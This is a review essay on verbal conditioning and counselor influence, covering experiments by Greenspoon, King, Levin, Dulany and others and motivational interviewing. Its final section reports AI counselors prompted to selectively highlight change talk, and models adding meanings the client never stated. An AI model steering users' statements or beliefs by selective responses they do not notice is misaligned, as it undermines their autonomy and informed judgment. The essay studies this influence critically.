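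Even if all its numbers were accurate, Verplanck's study would show little about belief. The students agreed with opinions and not with other kinds of statements, but they did not favor one opinion over its opposite. They counted "I think we should leave" and "I think we should stay" equally and agreed with both.

### "Good," "mm-hmm" and repeating people's words

In *Verbal reinforcement and interviewer bias* (1956), Donald Hildum and Roger Brown interviewed people about a philosophy of education. When the interviewer said "good" after favorable answers, their answers became more favorable. "Mm-hmm" had no effect. An obvious explanation is that "good" expresses approval, while "mm-hmm" may mean only that the interviewer is listening. The title reflects the practical worry that an interviewer who habitually says "good" could tilt a survey. But since people expressed these attitudes in the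 interview itself, they may have been adjusting their answers to suit the interviewer without changing their views.

"Good" is not always the stronger signal. Kennedy compared five signals on 72 women training to be teachers. Each believed she was helping a counselor practice listening, and could talk about whatever she liked. For the first six minutes, the counselor gave the signal at random moments, about every 25 seconds. For the next six, the counselor tried to give it after every self-reference (a statement about "I," "we" or "my"). A control group got random signals throughout, so their listener still responded, but the responses did not depend on what they said.

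| Signal after self-references | Average change in self-references | Women who increased (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Short paraphrase | +33% | 11 |
| "Mm-hmm" | +26% | 10 |
| "Good" | +15% | 8 |
| "Mm-hmm" with a nod and a smile | −5% | 5 |
| "I see" | −8% | 3 |
| Control: random signals | −9% | 2 |

Only paraphrase and plain "mm-hmm" did clearly better than the control, and the signals' effects differed reliably for only two of the three counselors. It is hard to say why "mm-hmm" would lose its effect when accompanied by a smile. "Good" may have been weak because it is an odd reply to "I'm majoring in elementary education," though it would make sense as a reply to an opinion on schooling.

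Paraphrase matters most here because it is close to Rogers's reflection, and other experiments with it had mixed results. Michael Merbaum found that restating people's words increased their statements about their own feelings, but "mm-hmm" and mild praise did not. In an experiment by Powell, restatement increased negative statements about the self but not positive ones. Adams and Frye found that reflection reduced personal statements. In 1962 Irene Waskow compared reflecting the content of what people said with reflecting their feelings. People talked more about content when the interviewer reflected it, but reflecting feelings produced no clear change.

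In Waskow's study, reflections of feeling did not have the effect that either followers of Rogers or behaviorists expected. Followers of Rogers believed that reflecting clients' feelings helped clients explore them, while behaviorists expected any attentive reply to increase whatever it followed.

### King's test of reflection

Calvin King's experiment comes closest to the question about Rogers. In *Verbal Conditioning and Transfer Effects in an Interview Setting* (1968), King used only reflection, without nods or praise, to test whether it would change how students talked about themselves and then how they saw themselves.

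King randomly assigned 75 psychology students to five groups of 15. Four groups had three 20-minute interviews over three or four days, which King presented as an opinion poll about college life. The students talked about topics like exams, dating and their families. In the first interview, King set a baseline by reflecting nothing and only encouraging students to go on when they fell silent. In the second and third interviews, he reflected as many positive self-references as he could in one group, negative ones in another, and both kinds in a third. He continued as in the first interview with the fourth group. The fifth group only took the tests, without any interviews.

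These are the average numbers of self-references in the first, second and third interviews.

| What King reflected | Positive self-references | Negative self-references |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 2.53 → 4.33 → 5.73 | 2.80 → 2.80 → 3.00 |
| Negative only | 2.93 → 3.80 → 3.80 | 1.93 → 3.53 → 5.13 |
| Both | 2.67 → 4.00 → 4.73 | 1.87 → 3.53 → 3.87 |
| Neither | 2.73 → 2.87 → 2.73 | 2.40 → 2.00 → 1.93 |

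When King reflected only one kind of statement, that kind more than doubled, while the control group barely changed. The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, because both groups had an interviewer who listened and reflected. The positive share of all self-references rose from 47% to 66% when he reflected only positive statements, and fell from 60% to 43% when he reflected only negative ones.

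When King reflected both positive and negative self-references, students talked about themselves nearly twice as often as they had at the start, but the positive share hardly moved, from 59% to 55%. He was still selective between self-references and everything else, but his selectivity between positive and negative statements was close to zero. This is what we would expect if the balance of what people say depends on how selectively the listener responds rather than on how much the listener responds.

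The effect is modest in absolute terms. A student whose positive statements King had reflected made about three more of them in 20 minutes than at the start, a difference a listener might not notice. Two other experimenters King cites, J. M. Rogers (not Carl Rogers) and K. P. Koenig, had increased negative statements about the self but failed to increase positive ones.

King coded the interviews himself, in random order and without labels, and a second judge's counts on a sample agreed well with his (a correlation of .86). But a coder listening to the tapes would presumably hear the reflections and could guess from them which group a student was in. Bias from such guesses seems unlikely to explain all of the differences between the groups, because they are large.

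King also never ran an extinction phase, in which he would have gone back to withholding reflections, so we can't tell from his figures whether students had learned to speak more positively about themselves or his reflections were just eliciting more positive statements. If a student said that she was good at cramming for exams and King reflected it, her next sentence about cramming might count as another positive self-reference, and enough of these exchanges would produce the whole increase. The further rise from the second interview to the third looks more like learning, but more positive statements also gave King more to reflect. He could have checked for learning by counting how often students praised themselves at the start of the third interview, before his first reflection.

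### After the signals stop

A 1963 experiment by Rudolf Moos, described by King, came closer to testing whether the effect lasts. People had eight 20-minute interviews. In four of them, the interviewer nodded and said "mmm-hmm" after one kind of statement, either about independence and asserting oneself or about affection. The control group got the same nod and murmur every 30 seconds, whatever they were saying. Both kinds of statement increased when the interviewer rewarded them, and they were still more common in an interview with the same person after the conditioning ended.

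Moos also had a second interviewer talk to everyone before and after. The effect mostly disappeared with this interviewer. People who had heard "mmm-hmm" after independent statements did make somewhat more of them than before, but neither group differed significantly from the controls. Participants seem to have learned how to talk to one interviewer and carried little of it over to the other.

After rewarding self-references, Kennedy returned to random signals for six minutes. Self-references did not fall significantly more in any rewarded group than in the control group. The change may have begun to last, or six minutes may have been too short for it to fade. The decline was quicker at Harvard, where the experimenters stopped responding.

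So the effect can outlast the signals by at least one conversation with the same listener. None of these experimenters followed people for months or used the sort of occasional reward that kept Skinner's pigeon pecking for hours.

### Does it reach what people believe?

Leonard Krasner reviewed this research several times. His 1958 review covered 31 studies, most of them with positive results. By 1966 he thought the experiments implied that "the therapist shapes the behavior of his patient to his own biases" (quoted in King). But nearly all of these experiments studied how people talked, and patients don't come to therapy to change how they talk. C. L. Winder had already raised the possibility in 1957 that a patient might learn to talk differently "and little else."

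King's own results fit Winder's description. Before and after the interviews, his students filled in an anxiety questionnaire and four measures of how favorably they saw themselves, socially and as students. On all four measures, the groups differed by less than expected from chance alone. Anxiety fell in all four groups that had interviews and rose in the group that had none, but it fell about as much in students whose statements King had never reflected as in the others. Talking to an attentive person for an hour may have been calming, but which statements King reflected made no detectable difference.

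This is evidence against a large transfer effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. With 15 students in a group, King would probably have missed a small or moderate shift, and he reflected their statements in only two short interviews. The tests also covered each student's overall view of herself, while the interviews dealt with topics like grading and dormitory rules.

Earlier experimenters also had little success in producing changes beyond the responses they rewarded. In 1960, J. M. Rogers used nods and "mmm-hmm" with 36 students who described themselves in a series of interviews. Negative self-references increased when he rewarded them, but the students' scores for anxiety and emotional adjustment did not change, and neither did the way they referred to themselves outside the interviews. Wimsatt and Vester changed psychiatric patients' answers to a scale of social introversion by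 saying "good," but found no effect on five other scales that normally rise and fall with it.

A few studies did find effects. Koenig found that students became *less* anxious after he rewarded negative statements about their academic work, perhaps because they had aired their worries without any bad consequence. If so, rewarding a kind of talk can shift feelings in the opposite direction from what people say. Ullmann, Krasner and Collins rewarded hospital patients for using emotional words in stories. Patients rewarded with a nod and "mmm-hmm" later received better ratings in group therapy, while those rewarded with a loud click from a machine did not improve significantly.

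King thought transfer might depend on how closely the later situation resembles the earlier one. He cited O. Ivar Lovaas, who gave children trinkets for speaking aggressively to a doll. These children then played more with a toy that hit a doll than children who had received trinkets for speaking nicely. Their actions changed as well as their words, but the reward was a physical object, and scolding one doll is similar to hitting another.

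Chester Insko's *Verbal Reinforcement of Attitude* (1965) provides the clearest evidence that a small spoken signal can affect an adult's attitude. Interviewers telephoned students at the University of Hawaii and asked their views on holding an extra Aloha Week, a local festival, in the spring. The interviewers said "good" after favorable answers with some students and after unfavorable answers with others. About a week later, the students filled out a classroom questionnaire about local issues that included a question on the same proposal. Those who had heard "good" after favorable answers still favored the proposal more than the others did.

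Insko's students were no longer talking to the caller who had said "good," so politeness can't easily explain their answers. But conditioning isn't the only possible explanation. A student who had never thought about a spring festival might have taken "good" as a sign that sensible people favored it, or she might have remembered speaking up for it and stayed consistent. These explanations should still concern someone worried about being steered, because in each case a listener's one-word replies affected what the student thought a week later.

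Insko's and King's results are compatible. Insko asked about a minor proposal on which few students were likely to have a settled view, and his later question matched the subject of the call. King tried to change opinions that students had formed of themselves over many years, and measured them with broad tests. Small signals can probably change a new or lightly held opinion more easily than an established one, but neither experiment compared the two. Insko also measured only a questionnaire answer. None of these experiments tested whether small signals affect an adult's high-stakes decisions, such as leaving a job.

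## Does the influence depend on people noticing it?

If people change what they say only after working out what earns a listener's approval, the listener's influence cannot be completely hidden from them. They have noticed a social cue, as a dinner guest might notice that the host enjoys talking about gardens, and they could choose to ignore it. But if people also change without working this out, a listener could steer someone who has no idea that it is happening. Psychologists argued for decades over which of these happens in verbal conditioning. They framed the debate as one about "awareness", but that word covers at least four things, and the woman with the bakery plan might have any of them.

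| Kind of awareness | What she could say after the session |
|---|---|
| Noticing the signal | "The counselor seemed interested in what I said." |
| Knowing the rule | "The counselor picked up what I said about the shop but not about my savings." |
| Knowing that she has changed | "I talked about the shop more and more." |
| Intending to comply | "I kept to the shop because the counselor seemed to want that." |

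She could easily tell her sister how attentive the counselor was without realizing that the attention followed her plans and not her doubts. Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike saw the same thing in 1962, when they repeated Greenspoon's experiment with male students. Maxwell (1970) reports in *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* that all the students noticed the experimenter's murmur, but none could say that it followed plural nouns.

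### Four questions or nineteen

Behaviorists expected people to be unaware of the reinforcement. Skinner had written, in a passage Dixon quotes, that "a reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the individual reinforced," and early interviews seemed to support him. Greenspoon's interview, which had only four questions, found that ten of his 75 students had connected the sounds with their words. In 1955 Charles Taffel tested 90 psychiatric patients with a task that many others copied. Each card showed a verb and six pronouns, from which the patient made up a sentence. With one group, the experimenter said "good" whenever the sentence began with "I" or "we." The word worked as a reward, yet a short interview found nobody who knew the rule. More than half of the studies in Krasner's 1958 review reported no aware participants.

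Saul Levin, who worked with Spielberger, suspected that the interviews were too short. In 1961 he gave 60 people a task much like Taffel's and then asked them 19 questions. Only three people showed in their answers to the first four questions that they knew the rule. The other 57 had increased their use of "we" significantly more than a control group had, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported conditioning without awareness. But answers to the next 15 questions showed that 16 more people knew the rule. These 16 had increased their use of "we" significantly more than the remaining 41, who did not differ from the controls.

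An average can hide a split like this. If 16 people each use "we" ten more times and the other 41 do not change, the average for all 57 rises by 2.8, which looks like a small effect on everyone.

One of Levin's results fits his conclusion less well. Some people had not noticed the word "good," yet their gains did not differ significantly from those of the aware group. Levin thought this might be real conditioning without awareness, but the groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they were alike.

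In *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969) replaced the interview with an objective test of awareness and again found that only aware people increased their use of the rewarded pronouns. Longer conditioning didn't produce larger gains or make more people aware, which is hard to explain if each "good" strengthens a habit a little.

### A wrong rule that works

Don Dulany explained how people could say more plural nouns without thinking about plurals. When he repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961, nobody named the correct rule. But 34 people thought he was studying their associations, and 11 of them believed that "mmm-hmm" meant they should stay in the same category. Someone who says "apples" and wants to stay with fruit will probably say "pears" and "plums" next, which are also plural. Dixon reports that the people with this belief showed the clearest increase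 in plural nouns. Those who only thought the study was about associations showed a moderate increase, and those with no theory did not differ from the controls.

A client could make the same mistake. The bakery woman might conclude that the counselor likes her to be cheerful. The counselor is following a different rule, but the woman's cheerful remarks would mostly be about the shop, so she would still talk about it more.

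The effect also depended on how people interpreted the sound. George Mandler and William Kaplan found that "mmm-hmm" had no overall effect on how many plural nouns people said. They then asked people how they had understood it. Those who heard it as encouragement had said more plural nouns, and those who heard it as a sign that they were going wrong had said fewer. None of them could state the rule. These opposite effects are hard to explain if the sound strengthens whatever it follows, as food does for a pigeon.

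In 1962 Dulany tried to separate knowing from complying. He rated what people thought earned the signal, what they thought the experimenter wanted, and what they had intended to do. These ratings correlated with performance at .36, .57 and .71 respectively, so they could account for 13%, 32% and 50% of the variation in performance. Intentions predicted behavior best, as expected if people were deciding what to say. However, people described their intentions after the task, and some may have inferred them from what they remembered doing.

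Spielberger's group found that wanting the reward also mattered. Among 61 male students, those who knew the rule and wanted to hear "good" learned more than those who knew it but didn't care. Those who didn't know the rule showed no learning.

### Verplanck's reply

Verplanck, who had sent students to condition their roommates, answered the critics in *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), later reprinted as *Verbal Concept "Mediators" as Simple Operants*. He argued that stating a rule is itself a behavior, which rewards can strengthen like any other. So we can't assume that a person's stated rule causes what the person does.

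To show this, he and Stuart Oskamp gave students 110 picture cards to sort. Cards with one main object belonged on the right and cards with two or more on the left. Before placing each card, students in two groups said aloud what rule they were following. In one of these groups, the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" according to where the card went. In the other, the experimenter judged only the stated rule. Once a student had been correct ten times in a row, the experimenter also began saying "wrong" after four in every ten correct responses.

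The first two columns of figures come from 50 later trials. The last column shows how many placements would be correct if students followed a correct rule whenever they stated one and otherwise guessed.

| What the experimenter judged | Correct rule stated | Card placed correctly | Expected from rule plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 48.4% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| Stated rule | 94.2% | 76.8% | 97.1% |

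The first group's results do not support Verplanck's conclusion that rewards had separated the rules students stated from their actions. Those students placed cards correctly more often than they stated correct rules, but a student with a wrong rule would still place about half the cards correctly, which accounts for the whole gap. The second group's shortfall of 20 points is harder to explain away, though some of it might come from ambiguous pictures, such as a rider on a horse. Dulany argued in 1963 that the finding was a statistical artifact, and Dixon accepted his argument.

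Verplanck had better evidence that people's rules can be worthless as explanations. He asked students to find the rule that made each picture a "plus" or a "minus," but the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" on a fixed schedule, regardless of their answers. All 25 students became sure of a rule that didn't exist. Verplanck also thought that people's accounts of their behavior after an experiment didn't match what they had done very well, and he called them "rationalizing, not reasoning."

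Krasner and Leonard Ullmann raised a related objection to long interviews, that fifteen increasingly pointed questions may lead people to a rule they had never considered. This could inflate the number of people counted as aware, but it does not by itself explain why the people Levin counted as aware were the ones who had changed.

Interviews can also miss awareness. *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research* (Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues, 1966) describes a study in which 60 women at a Boston secretarial school answered a questionnaire based on Levin's. The researchers judged 17% of them clearly aware and 8% vaguely aware. Women with a stronger need for social approval seemed less aware, though they were no more or less likely to change their pronouns. The researchers suspected that these women thought it polite not to see through the experiment.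 A few of the clearly aware women said they had decided whether to go along with it.

### Did awareness come first?

Even a perfect interview would not settle whether awareness produced the change in behavior or the change produced the awareness. Page (1969) pointed out both possibilities in similar experiments on attitudes. Someone who has begun 30 sentences with "I" and heard "good" each time has had more chances to notice the pattern than someone who has done so twice. *Revisiting Hebb*, a 2026 review of how people learn repeated material, sets two conditions for calling awareness necessary: people who remain unaware must show no learning, and everyone else must become aware before they improve.

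In 1964, DeNike collected evidence on the second condition by having people write down their thoughts during the experiment. He rewarded them for saying words that refer to human beings, and only those whose notes identified the rule began saying such words more often. But he acknowledged that a person might start saying them slightly more often, notice the rule as a result, and then say them even more.

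Weinstein and Lawson rewarded plural nouns with a signal and varied what they told people. Some people were told the rule halfway through, and they then did far better than everyone else. People told only that some kind of response was correct also improved. Those who heard the signal but were told nothing did no better than people who heard no signal. This is stronger evidence than any interview because the experimenters supplied the knowledge themselves. It shows that knowledge is enough to produce the change, and that the signal alone did little in that setting.

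Two other experiments support the behaviorists. Frederick Kanfer and John McBrearty rewarded people for choosing hostile words over neutral ones. When the words were intensely hostile, many people worked out the rule, and only those people changed their choices. When the words were mildly hostile, fewer people worked out the rule, but some of those who didn't still changed their choices. They may have had a vague idea, such as a preference for "unpleasant" words, that didn't count in the interview as working out the rule.

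In the other study, Paul Dixon and William Oakes gave 100 students Taffel's task and made some of them name colors in the pauses between cards, to give them less chance to think about the rule. These students changed as much as the others, but knowing the rule went with larger gains only among the others. On Dulany's theory, the distraction should have reduced the gains. But the distracted students may have found a rule, followed it, and forgotten it by the interview.

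### Brewer's review and the search for exceptions

William Brewer titled his 1974 review of the field "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans." He had sent a draft to his colleagues at the University of Illinois with a letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, explaining that he rejected "unconscious, automatic conditioning." He accepted that people in these experiments changed, but held that only their awareness and expectations could explain the change.

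Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, objects that Brewer set an impossible standard, because people always have some thoughts about an experiment and Brewer accepted even a loose match between those thoughts and the reward as an explanation. Hineline's best counterexample is a 1959 experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, who recorded thumb twitches too small to move the thumb visibly. Each twitch stopped or postponed a noise that spoiled some music. The twitches changed with their consequences, but people could not say what they were doing to control the noise. A 1985 repetition with better equipment gave similar results. It is hard to see how anyone could have followed a conscious rule about a movement they could not feel. But talking about a bakery is much more like the sentences in Levin's experiment than like a thumb twitch.

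In *Reinforcement without awareness* (1998), David Lieberman and colleagues told people they were in a telepathy study and asked them to say which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. The experimenter actually called answers right or wrong based on how loudly people spoke. People came to speak at the rewarded volume more often, without reporting any connection between their behavior and the results. In a second series, the researchers rewarded people for choosing words with a double letter, and found learning without awareness in three experiments.

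The effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to test irrelevant theories or seated them in uncomfortable chairs. Lieberman suggested that both prevented people from relaxing. The first finding could also mean that the people who usually learned had a partial idea of the rule, since people busy with irrelevant theories would be less likely to discover it. These are still the best experiments in favor of unaware learning with words, but they depended on features that people rarely attend to, whereas a listener's interest in one's plans is much easier to notice.

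Research on other kinds of conditioning remains divided. Greenwald and De Houwer (2017), in *Conscious and Unconscious Conditioning*, reported unconscious conditioning with different properties from the conscious kind. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, found no unconscious conditioning. Their 81 participants heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing and then felt a vibration in one hand. At first, each category went with a particular hand. Later, a mismatch between word and hand always led to a loud noise. In an interview that moved from open questions to specific ones, 50 participants could describe this rule, and only they showed brain activity that anticipated the noise.

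That rule required people to combine two cues, so an inattentive person would have had trouble learning it, consciously or not. Even before the noises began, the aware group's brain activity suggested that they were paying closer attention. But Pavlov and colleagues' result agrees with a meta-analysis they cite of 30 earlier studies, which found no compelling evidence of fear conditioning without awareness.

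A recurring problem is that an insensitive test of awareness makes people look unaware. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) describes this problem in brain-imaging research on perception. Researchers often inferred unconscious processing when a brain measure detected an effect that a test of awareness did not, without comparing how sensitive the two were. Levin had earlier shown much the same weakness in the four-question interview.

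### Knowing the rule without feeling influenced

For ordinary approval in conversation, the evidence favors Dulany and Levin. Most of the change seems to occur in people who have some idea of what the listener wants, even if the idea is wrong but still leads them to say things the listener approves of. The process is therefore less automatic than the early behaviorists believed, but the influence may still be hidden in practice. Sixteen of Levin's 19 aware people revealed what they knew only under extended questioning. Nobody questions a client that way after a counseling session, and knowledge she has never put into words may not help her resist.

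Knowing the rule is also different from knowing that one has changed, and experimenters asked about the change less often. Hildum and Brown did ask people whether the interviewer's reactions had influenced their answers on education. Maxwell reports that eight of the 20 people had noticed the interviewer saying "good," one thought it meant approval, and none thought the interviewer had influenced their answers. Since "good" had made the answers more favorable, at least some of these people were wrong about not being influenced.

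People outside a laboratory have even less reason to suspect anything. In 1963 Richard Centers had an assistant chat with people in what they thought was a waiting room. When they made certain kinds of statement, the assistant nodded, agreed or restated what they had said. People then offered more opinions and information but did not ask more questions, and Hineline counts them as unaware of the arrangement. Some may have sensed that the assistant enjoyed their opinions, as people often do in conversation, without thinking of this as influence. The bakery woman could likewise notice that the counselor responds when she talks about the shop, and conclude only that the shop must be a good idea.

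## What happens when counselors select on purpose?

Motivational interviewing is a counseling method for people who are unsure about changing a habit, usually drinking, smoking or drug use. The psychologist William Miller, who originated it, adopted Rogers's warm manner and his reflections, but not his promise to respond to everything the client says in the same way. Miller and Rose write in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009) that Miller's original model "focused on responding differentially to client speech." Truax found signs that Rogers did something similar unintentionally, whereas motivational interviewers do it on purpose, although their clients may not know it. Researchers have coded many motivational interviewing sessions statement by statement.

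The coders look for *change talk*, which favors changing the habit, and *sustain talk*, which favors keeping it. Some coders also rate each statement's strength from −5 to +5, as *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* explains. "I swear I will never use marijuana" is stronger change talk than "I want to cut back."

### One statement, three accurate reflections

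Suppose a man tells a counselor, "I know I should drink less, but having a few beers with my brother on Fridays is the only fun I get." The counselor could restate this in at least three ways.

| Reflection | What it keeps | What the man might say next |
|---|---|---|
| "You think you're drinking more than you should." | The case for change | "Yes, I lose most of Saturday." |
| "Fridays with your brother are the best part of your week." | The case against change | "We've done it since we were 20." |
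| "You enjoy those Fridays, and you also think you should drink less." | Both | Something on either side |

The man could truthfully answer "yes" to all three. Rogers would have had no reason to prefer one over the others, as long as the counselor was trying to understand. A motivational interviewer would usually choose the first, or the third because it ends on change.

Theresa Moyers, a psychologist who studies the method, described this choice in a podcast interview with Hinds and Kaplan, *Change Talk (Client Language in Helping Conversation)*. When a client voices both sides, she said, the interviewer can "make one of those sides grow stronger." She advised treating change talk as a thread and continuing to pull it. She added that a counselor could just as easily arrange a conversation so that the client ended up less willing to change. Unlike Rogers, Moyers regards influencing people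 as part of a therapist's job.

### Switching the approach within a session

Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, tested whether counselors could raise and lower the amount of change talk. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology counseled 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. In each session, the counselor alternated between two approaches, using each twice. In one, the counselor tried to evoke change talk and responded to it when it came. In the other, the counselor did a functional analysis, which explores what comes before and after a person's drinking, and did not respond specially to change talk.

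Change talk made up a larger share of what the students said when the counselor pursued it. The difference was 1.19 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. If the difference between the two approaches was normally distributed across students, the test result implies that about five in six voiced a larger share of change talk when the counselor pursued it.

This experiment is much better evidence of the counselor's influence than the recordings of Rogers. Each student was compared with themselves, and a student who was just becoming more willing to change would not have switched back and forth on the counselor's schedule. But the counselors probably changed their questions as well as their responses. "Why might you want to cut down?" directly prompts change talk, while a functional analysis can easily lead someone to describe what they enjoy about drinking. The experiment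 therefore can't show how much of the difference came from selective responses alone.

The result also looks more like elicitation than learning. If the students had learned a lasting tendency to argue for change, some of it would have carried over into the functional analysis and narrowed the gap.

Moyers and colleagues published a randomized trial in 2017 on influencing client language in substance use treatment. In the podcast interview, Moyers said two experiments by the group had changed what clients said. Nobody had yet tested whether clients did better as a result.

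### Reply by reply

Other researchers have counted which client statements follow which counselor replies in ordinary sessions, much as Bandura did for hostility. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* covers 109 sessions with heart patients who smoked. When the coach reflected something about quitting, the patient's next statement was change talk 76% of the time, compared with 66% after a question about quitting. When the coach reflected or asked about continuing to smoke, the next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time.

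*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports the same pattern in 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. Questions about not taking medication led to sustain talk 58% of the time and to change talk 8%. Questions that covered both sides led to change talk 36% of the time and to sustain talk 19%.

Encouragement without a direction had less effect, so the subject of a reply may matter more than how approving it is. In the medication sessions, nine out of ten affirmations and reminders that the patient was in control led to a neutral statement. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* describes a similar result in treatment for substance use. Reflections and questions about change drew change talk, but a group of other replies that the method recommends hardly affected the odds of it. (Affirmations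 did better among college students in a program on drinking.) Kennedy had likewise found that a short paraphrase increased self-references more than "good" did.

These percentages probably overstate the counselor's influence. A counselor usually reflects something about quitting because the patient has just mentioned quitting, and people often stay on a subject for more than one sentence. A fairer comparison would take only moments when the patient has just voiced change talk, and compare what the patient says next depending on whether the counselor reflects it.

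### Does the talk predict what clients do?

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom were not seeking treatment. They examined whether counselors' use of recommended skills, such as open questions, reflections and affirmations, was associated with more change talk, and whether clients' talk predicted drinking, drug use and other risky behavior at follow-up.

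| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of recommended replies and amount of change talk | .55 |
| Number of recommended replies and amount of sustain talk | .40 |
| Recommended share of replies and change talk's share of talk about the habit | .11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behavior | −.01 |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behavior | .19 |
| Change talk's share of talk about the habit and later risky behavior | −.16 |

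The first two correlations are high partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. They also show that the recommended skills bring out both sides of a client's ambivalence. The third correlation, which uses shares to correct for session length, is small. But a counselor can reflect sustain talk as skillfully as change talk, so this figure measures how closely counselors followed the method overall and may understate the effect of selecting.

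The amount of change talk did not predict what clients did later, but more sustain talk, meaning talk against change, predicted worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which reports on treatment for depression and harmful drinking in Goa, India, also found that sustain talk was what mattered for drinking. Counselors may help mainly by not encouraging clients to defend the habit. Or sustain talk may be only a symptom, since a man who has little wish to stop drinking will probably say so and keep drinking, whatever the counselor reflects. Moyers made the same point about change talk by comparing it to smoke, which may show that there is a fire without having caused it.

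Counselors' replies correlate with clients' talk at .11, and clients' talk correlates with their behavior at .16. Even if both links were causal, their combined effect would be tiny, about .02 (.11 × .16). More selective counselors might have a larger effect, but these studies don't show how much larger.

Training does not guarantee that counselors will shift the balance of talk toward change. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* reports on counselors who learned the method and met most of the standards for using its techniques. Statements in favor of change, or change talk, made up only 48% of what their visitors said for or against change, below the benchmark of 78%. These visitors improved on several risk factors for suicide, but no more than those who talked to counselors using the helpline's usual approach. Because the trained counselors drew out so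 little change talk, the study was a weak test of its effects.

### Why reflections seem to do nothing on average

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples totaling 2,710 clients to see whether therapists' reflections were associated with better results, such as a more productive next statement from the client or fewer symptoms after therapy. The correlation was about .02 overall, −.01 for the client's next statement and .03 for outcomes after therapy.

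This result is compatible with the studies of smoking and medication, where reflections strongly predicted what came next. If reflecting either change talk or sustain talk draws more of the same, the effects will largely cancel in a study that counts all reflections together. King had seen similar canceling when he reflected both positive and negative self-references.

If direction matters, reflections of change talk should do better than reflections in general. They did, with a correlation of .12, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −.08 to .31, so the true relation could be zero or fairly useful. Summaries had a similar correlation, .15, with an even wider interval. Elliott and colleagues still recommend reflecting change talk, especially with clients who are ambivalent about a habit that harms them. That advice is reasonable, but their data support it only weakly.

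Some of their methods may have masked real effects. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, they entered its correlation as zero. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which would make reflections look less helpful than they are.

Elliott and colleagues distinguish reflections from empathy, which earlier meta-analyses had linked to better outcomes with a correlation of .28. A counselor can produce many reflections without understanding the client well, so the number of reflections is a poor guide to how well the counselor understands the client or where the counselor is leading the client.

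### What a restatement keeps, drops and adds

The communication researcher Janet Bavelas and her colleagues examined therapists' restatements word by word, a method they call microanalysis. They looked at which of the client's words a therapist kept, dropped or altered, and what the therapist added. In 2013 Harry Korman, Bavelas and Peter De Jong compared three kinds of therapy. Solution-focused therapists, who concentrate on what clients want and what already works, kept a larger share of clients' exact words than cognitive-behavioral therapists and motivational interviewers did. They also added fewer interpretations.

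Like the bakery counselor, a therapist can keep a client's exact words and still not be neutral. In an earlier microanalysis, Christine Tomori and Bavelas found that solution-focused therapists' questions and restatements were mostly positive, while those of client-centered therapists were mostly negative. Both microanalyses covered only a few sessions by expert therapists, so they are better evidence of how widely restatements can vary than of what is typical of each school.

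Clients can correct an inaccurate restatement. Elliott and colleagues describe a client they call Paula, whose therapist guessed wrongly at why she felt like a failure. Paula sighed, stayed silent for almost nine seconds, said no, and then gave her own explanation.

In a later session, Paula said she had become more assertive, even a little aggressive, and worried about finding the right balance, though she added that it was coming along all right. In summarizing, the therapist emphasized a healthy balance and played down the risk that Paula would put people off. Paula agreed emphatically, and Elliott and colleagues present the exchange as an example of successful empathy. It may well have been, but the therapist also gave more weight to her progress than to her worry.

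A client's freedom to object therefore protects better against inaccurate reflections than against selective ones. Paula could reject a wrong guess, but the man who drinks with his brother would find all three reflections true.

### Instructing an AI counselor to select

Developers have written this selection into AI counselors' instructions. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a prompt that explained the method. They instructed the models to "be selective in summarising, to highlight change talk," but not to sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk. They also listed more change talk and less sustain talk among the signs of a successful session. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* describes Aimi, an AI interviewer built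 on a method in which the interviewer "reflects and reinforces" change talk.

The standard scoring scale also rewards selection. Jha and colleagues used the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, designed for judging human counselors. Raters give one to five points each for "cultivating change talk" and "softening sustain talk," and the average of the two is the counselor's technical score. A counselor who encouraged both kinds of talk equally would presumably score poorly.

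All ten models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, reached at least fair competence on the scale's overall ratings. Jha and colleagues then tested the best three on transcripts of 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients. For each transcript, they ranked the three models and the psychiatrist by a combined score that penalized long replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on 26 transcripts and the psychiatrist on seven. Complex reflections add meaning or emphasis to what the client has said. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's.

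One exchange shows how a reply can add meaning. A client whose father drank heavily said that before graduating they had never smoked or drunk alcohol and had been more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay," and the client went on to mention hockey and badminton. Gemini replied that the client had made "a very conscious choice" to take a different direction from the father. Google's smaller Gemma model described "a real commitment to your health and well-being," although the client had mentioned sports and not health. Both replies treated a few facts about the client's youth as evidence of a determination to stay sober.

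The scale may favor replies like these. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection, but it scores no points. The psychiatrist also had to answer live and typically used seven words per reply, compared with 27 to 46 for the three models.

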